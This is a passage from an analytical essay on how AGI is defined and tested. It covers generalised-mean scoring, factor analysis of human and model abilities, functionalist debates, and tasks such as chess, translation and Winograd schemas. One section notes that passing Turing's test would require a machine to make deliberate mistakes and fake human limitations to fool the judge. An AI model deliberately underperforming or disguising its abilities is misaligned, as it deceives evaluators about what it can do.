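| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati writes that the geometric mean falls to near zero for both models, but 16% is not near zero, and the figure depends heavily on the replacement value. It matches a replacement value of 10⁻⁶ on a scale from 0 to 1. His formula puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where the same value would give about 10%. On the 0-to-1 scale, 10⁻³ would give about 31% and 10⁻¹² about 4%. These results differ even though GPT-5's memory is equally absent in all the calculations. The published 24% is also sensitive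 to the replacement value, because the area under the curve includes the geometric mean and its neighbours.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract puzzle test on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and the same models would have scored differently on harder or easier puzzles, which would have removed the match.

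The choice of mean has no effect on what counts as AGI if the pass mark is 100%, because every one of these means reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. It starts to matter as soon as somebody accepts a lower mark. The next table gives the lowest score that a system could have in one domain and still pass, assuming that it is perfect in the other nine:

| Pass mark | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest domain |
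|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 11% | 29% | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 47% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a pass mark of 90%, the ordinary average requires no particular domain, while the geometric mean requires at least 35% in every domain. A forecaster has to know which mean is in use before deciding whether to wait for long-term storage. Neither mean provides a reason for the minimum it sets. Fourati prefers a strict mean mainly because, he argues, people's abilities depend on one another and the weakest component often limits an engineered system. That may be true of memory, but his formula applies the same penalty to whichever domains are on the list.

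A system's score also depends on how finely the list divides ability. GPT-5 scores 60% for hearing because it transcribes speech perfectly and has a fairly good voice, though it gets nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. Fourati shows that taking a geometric mean of these smaller abilities brings hearing down to almost nothing. Reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if each smaller ability has the same weight. He concludes that the published domain scores are inflated. Another reading is that any rule that penalises zeros this heavily will give any system, or any person, a very low score once the list is fine enough, because there is always something they cannot do.

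The generalised mean does not depend on a theory of human abilities. Fourati also applies it to 17 ordinary benchmarks for four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and again finds that it falls steeply at negative exponents. He grants that the result is only as good as the set of benchmarks, so whoever chooses the set still has to decide what is essential.

### "Most" and "a wide range"

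Other definitions have a combining rule but no list. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues) rates a system separately on the breadth of its abilities and on its performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) explains that the framework placed frontier language models on its first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserved "Competent AGI" for a level that no public system had reached and that best fits what most people had meant by AGI.

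The framework asks for competence across "a wide range" of tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd finds this vague and contrasts it with the fixed list of ten abilities in the later battery. One advantage of the vague wording is that it rules out a chess program without requiring any particular task, such as musical judgement or mouse control. However, two people can look at the same failures and disagree about whether the remaining range is wide. Of the abilities the framework names, the metacognitive ones are the easiest to defend as strict requirements, since a system that cannot learn a new skill or notice that it needs help will struggle with almost any unfamiliar job.

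OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", so no single occupation is required. "Most" could be measured by number of occupations, hours worked or wages paid. Each would give a different answer, and the choice can decide whether AGI needs a body. A system confined to a computer could meet the definition only if physical work made up less than half of the total on the chosen measure. The same list of machine failures could therefore lead to opposite forecasts, depending on which labour statistic is used.

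The charter's definition requires autonomy, and a system cannot make up for lacking it with other strengths. As Business Standard points out, the definition has two parts, and a system must be able to do the work without a person directing every action. *Levels of AGI* treats autonomy separately from breadth and performance, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. There is a case for doing so, because a company might closely supervise a very capable system for safety, and the supervision would not make the system any less general.

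Astra's results do not settle whether it meets the charter's definition. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, it scored 59.3%. The charter requires a comparison with people doing the same work, but these scores are only success rates, and the tasks cover a small part of the economy.

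Metaculus's long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive uses the strict rule, despite the word "weakly". A single system must pass a text-only version of Turing's conversation test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college admission test) and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen. Because all four are required, a system that could do everything else, including most of the world's office work, would not resolve the question if it failed to learn the game.

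The forecasting question can be useful even if AGI doesn't need to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. The game stands in for exploring an unfamiliar place where rewards are rare, and a forecasting site needs criteria that leave little room for dispute. That capability may well be strictly required for AGI, though the game itself is not. A developer could train a system specially on the game or never try it, so the question could resolve years before or after a system acquires the underlying capability.

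### Choosing the definition before the verdict

Huang's and Brockman's announcements in September 2026 did not include a test. The AGI Society then compared Astra against a large collection of proposed tests. Besides those already described, the collection included the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something its designers cannot explain by its design, and the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which measures how well an agent adapts to automatically generated environments. The comparison also covered work on robots, scientific discovery and driving.

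The society's comparison mainly shows how much evidence is missing. For both Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the society could point only to results from earlier GPT models. Diario TI reports that the society separates direct evaluations of Astra from results for older systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test, and that it concludes that the published evidence does not yet show Astra to be AGI. The missing results do not show that Astra would fail those tests. The comparison also doesn't establish that a general system must pass all of them. Requiring every test would mean that AGI must be able to drive a car and make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, while if any one test were enough, a system that converses well might already qualify. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

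Aguilera Briones proposes settling the definition of AGI before judging whether a system meets it, because the verdict depends largely on details that a definition leaves open, such as how much access and effort a task allows. He therefore scores candidate definitions on five criteria for how well they can decide public disputes. He also audits who wrote each definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.

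Aguilera Briones tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim is supported only under a definition based on task performance. It is not supported under definitions based on a profile of human abilities, levels of capability or the efficiency of learning, and it can't be judged under an economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The claim's wording partly explains this result, because it compares systems with a well-educated adult on only "many" tasks, whereas the battery built on that standard covers all of them. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, and he says that the method still needs independent users.

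Verdicts on Astra are similarly split. Forrester classifies it as "competent AGI", which it defines as a system that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over days and identifies gaps in its own knowledge without reliably filling them. According to Diario TI, Forrester's analysts admit that the learning they observed does not last beyond a session. A system with that limitation could not be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Forrester's definition does not even require work across domains, which most people would take "general" to mean.

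Small changes of wording can also move forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey whose median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The experts gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that could do every task more cheaply than workers could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by a difference in the abilities required.

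A definition declared first can still be a bad one, and someone who already knows a model's results can choose one that suits them. Marcus and Brundage avoided this by publishing their tasks three years before the deadline and agreeing to let judges decide. A declaration also has to specify the harness. If the pass mark on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar puzzle games, were 90%, Astra would pass with the harness that keeps its earlier reasoning and fail with the standard one, at every level of reasoning effort listed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

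## Reasoning from the human mind to machine requirements

People who say that AGI needs some human faculty rarely spell out their reasoning. In full, it goes like this:

1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Their generality depends on certain faculties, such as memory and reasoning.
3. Any system of equal breadth must have the same faculties.
4. Therefore AGI requires those faculties.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that every other system needs what people need. The claims about people only determine which faculties are listed. For example, the University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* observes that children learn through touch, movement and shared attention, that these experiences later ground abstract reasoning, and that AI has no such grounding. AI has no childhood,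 but this limits what it can do only if nothing else can ground abstract reasoning.

### The case for taking people as the model

The best-known example is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017). People can recognise and redraw an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once. They can also learn to play the Atari game *Frostbite* in about two hours, whereas a leading neural network of the time scored far lower after about 924 hours of play. Lake and colleagues attributed the gap to what people bring to a new problem, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's goals, causal models, and the habit of building new ideas from familiar parts.

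This argument is stronger than an appeal to resemblance because it starts from a measured difference in performance and offers a reason for it. If these abilities let people learn from so little experience, a machine that has to learn from equally little may need something like them. But a machine that can train for a thousand hours has less need to learn that way, and Lake and colleagues were writing about machines with human-like learning and thought, not about every possible general system.

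Google DeepMind's framework covers more of the mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) names ten faculties that research on human cognition suggests are important. Eight are building blocks: perception, output generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that the ten capture the key capabilities a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable. They argue from what each faculty makes possible. A system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long tasks, and one with little social understanding would probably struggle with complex social interactions. They add that researchers still have to demonstrate these links.

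Burnell and colleagues' framework measures what a system accomplishes and leaves open how it does so. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and note that the division between long-term and short-term memory may be one of them. A forecaster who treats the ten faculties as strict requirements is therefore claiming more than they do.

They do say firmly that a system lagging behind people in any of the ten faculties could not match the generality of human intelligence. Whether that is right depends on which people the system is compared with. Under their protocol, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests as the system, which gets a percentile for each faculty. A score below the median on even one counts as a sign of "significant cognitive weaknesses". If the ten scores were independent,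 only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real figure is higher because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would be one person in eleven. The other ten would show signs of significant weakness by this standard, even though they are generally intelligent.

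Nobody could apply the protocol in full when the framework appeared. The framework's sample profiles are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google launched a public competition to fill these gaps, and Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it the next day in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

### Are humans general?

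*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) denies that humans are generally intelligent in any meaningful way. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-standing critic of language models as a path to human-level AI. The paper argues that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to survival. Walking feels easier to people than chess, for example, although chess is much easier for computers. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive the problems they are unable to solve.

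In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered an earlier version of the argument by saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment. He argued that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt even that, and reply that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

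Both sides overstate their case. A home computer with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, but nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. The important word in Hassabis's claim is "learn", and how well people learn within real limits is an empirical question. Most of the possible problems outside the tiny sliver have no pattern to discover, like memorising an endless table of random digits, and failing at them is no great handicap. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems. But the problems people care about are a small and unusually orderly subset, and one method can beat another across that whole subset.

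If AGI means a system with roughly human breadth, the dispute makes little difference to the argument about requirements, because humans have that breadth by definition, whatever one calls it. But the point about evolution is a problem for a later step in the argument. If evolution fitted human faculties to survival in a physical environment, some of them may serve that survival and have little to do with breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop lists of competencies and measure how quickly a system learns useful new tasks, which would give a forecaster who agreed one capability to track instead of ten.

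### What differences between people can reveal

AGI researchers often use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to identify the faculties that human generality depends on, and Hendrycks and colleagues drew on it for the ten domains in their battery. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that Charles Spearman pioneered in 1904, when he noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

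Researchers give the same tests to many people, calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, and look for a few underlying factors that would produce those correlations. In the simplest case there is one factor, and each test has a loading, λ, which is its correlation with that factor. The correlation between two tests should then be the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test has 0.7, they should correlate at 0.56, the product of the two loadings. When two tests correlate more strongly than this, as arithmetic and geometry might, researchers add a narrower factor that only those tests share. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets in this way and published the resulting hierarchy in 1993. Narrow abilities are at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge are in the middle, and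 a single general factor, g, is at the top.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that one factor, g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, and that versions of g from independently constructed test batteries correlate above 0.95.

However, every number in such an analysis comes from differences between people. A faculty that everyone has to the same degree produces no differences, so it leaves no trace in the results however much people depend on it. Suppose that a person's score on test i depends on a faculty f that varies from person to person, a faculty c that is the same in everyone, and an independent element of chance, eᵢ:

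xᵢ = aᵢf + bᵢc + eᵢ

The covariance between two tests, from which researchers calculate their correlation, is then:

cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = aᵢaⱼ × var(f)

The shared faculty c drops out of the formula whatever the value of bᵢ. For example, factor analysis of test scores will never produce a breathing factor, even though nobody can take a test without breathing. The same goes for any mental ability that all the test-takers share equally, such as realising that a question calls for an answer. Factor analysis can also pick out abilities that intelligence doesn't require. People differ a great deal in how well they hear musical pitch, so pitch can show up as a separate ability, although plenty of intelligent people are very bad at it.

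Requiring sight and hearing for general intelligence would wrongly imply that Helen Keller fell short of it. Keller became deaf and blind at nineteen months, but she learned language through touch, earned a degree from Radcliffe College and wrote several books. A deaf adult can score at most 88 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, and Keller would have lost another ten points for vision. That leaves at most 78, before any deduction for other tasks that need sight or hearing.

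A defender of the battery could answer that Keller still had touch, and that the real requirement is some way of taking in information. This is a much better requirement, but it comes from considering what a mind with no input could do, not from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Under DeepMind's framework, a system may not need every sense, but the first version covers vision, hearing and text in detail and leaves touch for later because its importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. A list based on typical people can therefore leave out a sense that someone like Keller relies on.

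Brain injuries are better evidence of which faculties are necessary, because they remove a faculty that nearly everyone else has. In 1953, surgeons treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed parts of his brain, and he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation, but he needed care for the rest of his life. He would probably meet a definition of general intelligence based on reasoning, but probably not one based on paid work. This evidence comes only from human brains, whose parts developed together and may depend on one another in ways that the parts of a machine do not.

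Researchers also disagree about whether the factors correspond to anything in the mind. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a real capacity that causes people to do well on tests. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. A later theory holds that abilities help one another develop. If either theory is right, g summarises the scores and is not something a machine could have or lack.

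### Factor analysis of AI models

Researchers have since run the same kind of analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* describes the analogy as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)" (2025), because the method finds shared patterns in scores whatever produced them. Four studies looked for a general factor:

- Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models.
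- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on widely used benchmarks.
- *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers 83 models and is restricted to creative work.
- Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had complete results on his five core benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to the first factor |
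|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different techniques and a short list of tests tends to give a higher figure. With five benchmarks, the first factor in Krakauer's method would account for 20% even if the scores were unrelated. Still, all four figures are above the usual human range, partly because models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out. When Krakauer removed the upward trend over time, his figure fell from 90% to 77%.

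A strong general factor is compatible with the jagged profiles of current models, because correlations between benchmarks depend on how models compare with one another, not on how they compare with people. For example, if three models scored 90, 70 and 50 in mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 in office work, where a typical person scored 80, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but every model would be far below the human level at office work. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises the related problem that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single scale of difficulty fits both.

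The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a weakening of the general factor. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as developers added lengthy reasoning and outside tools. The evidence for this is thin. Four models are too few for his significance test, and where he could run it, it never confirmed a second factor. When he pooled all the models on these benchmarks, the general factor still explained 93% of the variation. Saturation could also produce a decline, because once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations.

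Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on his five core benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. Because the five benchmarks load almost equally on the general factor, each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, so some have to be negative when others are positive. Even if the remainders were only random noise, their average correlation would be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24. Individual pairs may still be informative, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, which stay positively correlated.

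Studies disagree even on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts the single factor found by Ilić and Gignac with the three found in a 2023 analysis by Burnell and others: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one dominant dimension and a lesser one named after Anthropic's Claude models. The blog attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models studied and to benchmarks that cover too little of cognition.

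Burnell and colleagues did not include creativity among their ten faculties, partly because novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. *AGC-Bench* found a creativity factor that remains after controlling for performance on a test of letter-string analogies. This means only that some models are consistently more creative than others of similar reasoning ability. It doesn't show that a general system has to be creative, so on its own it doesn't justify adding creativity as an eleventh required faculty.

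Factor analysis of models, like factor analysis of people, can only detect abilities that vary among those tested. If no model in a study retains anything between sessions, lasting memory cannot appear as a factor, even if its absence is what keeps all of them from being general. Ilić and Gignac also could not tell whether the factor they found reflected general intelligence or only "artificial general achievement", since the models may have learned much of what the tests cover during training.

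### Must equal breadth come from the same faculties?

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical with one particular state of the human brain, because an octopus has a very different nervous system and could presumably be in pain too. He thought a state counts as pain because of its role in the creature's life, including what causes it and what the creature does as a result. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state, and Bakshi took this idea from Fodor.

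Like Fodor's version, Putnam's argument counts only against requiring a particular mechanism. It doesn't show that a machine could be general without any memory. That would require arguing that different sets of capabilities can produce equal breadth, and Putnam's example of an octopus that feels pain through a different mechanism from ours doesn't support that claim.

A defender of the human list can also argue that different systems facing the same problem are forced into the same solution. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, probably because there are few good ways to form a sharp image from light. If there are also few good ways to handle an unfamiliar job, machines may arrive at planning and memory for the same reason people did. But insects see with compound eyes, so even eyes have more than one workable design, and the best one depends on the animal's size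 and needs.

The main question is how far machines face the same limits as people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has one lifetime to learn. An AI developer can use a data centre, train a model on more text than anyone could read in thousands of years, and copy the result. Burnell and colleagues explain some abilities by scarcity, calling attention critical when a system has limited cognitive resources and forgetting important for efficient storage and retrieval. A machine with far greater resources might manage with less of either, though no machine has unlimited resources. The case for requiring a machine to draw valid conclusions doesn't depend on scarcity, because a system that reasons badly makes mistakes however much memory it has.

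Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that general intelligence does not have to resemble human intelligence. In their *Nature* comment, as Johnson explains, they distinguish what intelligence requires from what people happen to have because of evolution. They do not require perfection, because people have false memories and biases, and they do not require mastery of everything, because no individual has it. They also argue that intelligence does not require movement, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

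Hawking's example shows that a person can remain highly intelligent with almost no movement, but not that a person can become intelligent without it, because he moved normally as a child and fell ill as a young adult. The University of Western Australia's argument is about becoming intelligent, so his example does not refute it. Children with spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence, because some of them never walk and still develop normal intelligence.

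Each human exception shows only that a person can do without one faculty while most of the others are intact. Keller lacked two senses but had an excellent memory, and Molaison could not form new lasting memories but could see and hear. No one has shown that a person could do without everything on the list at once. Even if Chen and colleagues are right about each item they dismiss, a machine that lacks all of them could still fall short of general intelligence.

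Critics mainly object that the comment judges machines and people by what they do. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and the concept of intelligence comes from human behaviour. Engineers built language models to predict text and know their operating principles, which Vannacci thinks is enough to explain the models' behaviour. He would accept that a machine was generally intelligent only on evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain what it did.

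Probably no machine could meet that condition. A detailed enough description of a system's mechanism accounts for everything the system does, so the condition excludes any machine whose workings people understand. If neuroscientists explained the human brain just as fully, the same reasoning would count against human intelligence, unless humans were exempt by definition. It is also unclear how much the operating principles explain. "Predicting text" describes what engineers trained the model to do, but Bergen told Johnson that researchers have no detailed account of how its abilities emerged.

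Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* traces the comment's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that a machine which consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. It objects that the industry has adopted this theory as a design goal and builds systems to produce the signs of thought in language. That is a good reason to distrust fluent conversation as a test. But neither the article nor Vannacci's letter identifies a task that the models would fail, so neither adds to a list of required tasks.

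### What the human case does establish

Humans prove that general intelligence is physically possible. Anyone who claims that no machine could ever have it must explain why the obstacle doesn't apply to the brain, which is also a physical system. Humans also show that their faculties are enough for intelligence as broad as a human's. A general system therefore doesn't need abilities that people lack, such as taking in text directly as data or measuring distance with a laser, although both are useful to current machines.

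Evidence from humans is more useful for ruling out requirements than for establishing them. If a person who is clearly generally intelligent lacks an ability, that ability is probably not strictly required. Sight, hearing and pitch perception are each probably unnecessary for this reason, although removing several abilities at once needs separate evidence. Some broader abilities remain candidates because every clearly intelligent person has them. These are some way of taking in information and acting on it, the ability to learn, memory that lasts at least long enough to finish a thought, and sound reasoning.

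A capability that people share is weaker evidence of a requirement for general intelligence than the number of people suggests, because they all inherited the same basic brain design. Studying other species widens the sample. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz) recommends using research on animal minds to avoid both overstating and understating what AI can do. Octopuses are especially informative because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. A capability that evolved separately in both lines is a better candidate for a requirement than one found only in people. It may still reflect needs that a machine lacks, though, since octopuses also have bodies to feed and a limited lifetime in which to learn.

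The next step is to test the remaining candidates on machines. In the kind of experiment Reynolds described, researchers could disable a capable agent's ability to keep information between sessions and give it a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. If the agent did worse only on memory tests, lasting memory would look optional for that kind of system. If it did worse on all kinds of tasks, the case for requiring lasting memory would be much stronger, at least for systems built the same way.

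## Tasks that machines mastered by a non-human route

Machines have mastered some tasks without the faculties that people use for them. For several of these tasks, experts had predicted that only a machine with something like those faculties could succeed.

### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their own program imitated human players by examining only moves that served a goal, such as protecting the king or controlling the centre. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

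In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone at it. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage, in which Hofstadter predicts that programs that strong would be "programs of general intelligence" and might turn down a game because they were bored and preferred to discuss poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step back from a task and see it as a whole, and he thought a program with that ability would not confine itself to chess.

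In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It worked by searching and scoring positions. A program of this kind follows possible continuations several moves ahead, gives each final position a score, and works backwards on the assumption that both sides choose their best moves. If V(p) is the value of position p to the player whose turn it is, then:

V(p) = the largest value of −V(q) among all positions q that one move can reach

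The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is equally bad for the other. Where the search stops, the program estimates V with a scoring formula. Deep Blue's formula weighed thousands of features, such as the king's safety and the arrangement of the pawns.

*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million chess positions a second and the human player's at two. In three minutes, a typical allowance for one move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions and the human 360. A position has about 35 legal moves on average, so 36 billion positions cover every continuation to a depth of only about seven moves, counting both sides' moves. Deep Blue searched deeper by using alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a continuation once the program has determined that one of the players would avoid it. At best, this nearly doubles the depth.

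After Kasparov won an earlier match against Deep Blue in 1996, Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noted that the machine could not explain what checkmate is or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. He still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to find the machine's weaknesses. A year later, an improved Deep Blue won without being able to step outside the game. Davis had allowed for this, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract will always be far more adaptable than one who can't. Hofstadter said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't, and he compared the machine's method to flying without flapping wings.

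Deep Blue played champion-level chess but was not a general system, so it shows that this skill is not sufficient for general intelligence but doesn't settle whether AGI requires chess. General intelligence does not require champion-level chess, since nearly all humans would lose to a grandmaster. Ordinary chess is harder to rule out as a requirement. Most people would doubt that a system was general if it could not learn the rules and play a sensible game after some practice, but they would doubt it just as much if the game were draughts.

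Deep Blue's success shows that chess doesn't require the ability to step back that Hofstadter describes, but it doesn't show that general intelligence can do without it. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game has a clear result. According to Chess Programming Wiki, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, observed that chess programs depend on having few moves worth considering at each turn. Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, and programs didn't beat its best players until 2016, after DeepMind had combined search with neural networks.

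### Problems thought to be as hard as AGI

Researchers expected many problems, including chess, to require a general system. They came to call such problems "AI-complete", a term that Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other NP problem into it, so that a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving them all.

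*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) applies the same idea to AI, defining an AI problem as AI-complete if a computer can convert every other AI problem into it in polynomial time, which means the conversion time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Turing's conversation test qualifies because a judge can put any problem to the machine as a question.

Calling translation or vision AI-complete, by analogy with NP-complete problems, was only a conjecture. Mathematicians can prove that a problem is NP-complete because NP has an exact definition, but there is no such definition for the problems that need intelligence. Turing's test qualifies as AI-complete only in an idealised form in which the machine must handle any question, whereas a real judge has time for a few dozen.

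Turing's test also requires a machine to fake human limitations, which general intelligence probably doesn't need. Turing foresaw that a judge might recognise a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, so the machine would have to make mistakes on purpose. *Building Safer AGI* adds that AI tends to go from human-level to superhuman performance quickly, after which designers have to limit a system's abilities to make it pass for a person. A general system that was bad at faking these limitations would fail the test, so passing it is probably not a strict requirement.

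### Machine translation

Translation seemed a strong candidate for an AI-complete task because a translator has to know what the text is about. In the Georgetown experiment of 1954, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and the researchers expected to solve machine translation within a few years. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that they could not. To translate a sentence about a toy box in a pen, a machine must know that the box would fit in a playpen but not in a writing instrument, and he thought it hopeless to give a machine enough such knowledge. The ALPAC report, written for the US government in 1966, confirmed that progress was much slower than the researchers had promised.

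Developers eventually worked around Bar-Hillel's objection without writing the knowledge down. Their programs learned from millions of sentences paired with human translations that indirectly show which words belong together. Statistical programs of this kind became widely useful in the 2000s, and neural networks improved on them from 2016. In 2018, Microsoft reported that its system matched professional translators on sentences from Chinese news stories. Other researchers soon found that readers judging whole documents still preferred the human translations.

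By then, programs that could only translate were handling routine texts in about a hundred languages, so routine translation is not AI-complete. Flawless translation of any text, including poems and contracts, may still be, but that is a different task. As critics add more knowledge and judgement to the task, the claim that only AGI could do it becomes easier to defend but less informative about translation.

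### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque designed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a short test that a machine could not pass without common sense. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine has to identify what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Testers pick one sentence at random from each pair, so a simple rule such as choosing the nearest noun will be right only half the time. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one that asks whether a racing car or a school bus was going "so fast".

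People score about 95% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, and guessing gives 50%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how machines closed most of that gap within a few months. The 2018 figure below comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which describes it as the first better-than-chance result on the published sentences.

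| Date | Test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun questions at the only competition | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 published sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | WNLI, a related set of questions | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 sentences | 90.1% |

Most 2016 entrants relied on hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The systems that succeeded in 2019 were language models with extra training on sentences similar to those in the test.

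Hofstadter predicted this outcome in a February 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for this one type of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including two people who developed the test with Levesque, agree that he was right and conclude that solving Winograd schemas is not a surrogate for common sense.

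Part of their evidence is that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. For example, when a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, "repair" is more closely associated with roofs than with trees. These sentences alone cannot explain the result, because even if the best system got all 37 right by association, it must still have answered about 89% of the others correctly. Other faults probably mattered more. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and others, who blamed lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and answers leaked from the training data. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly.

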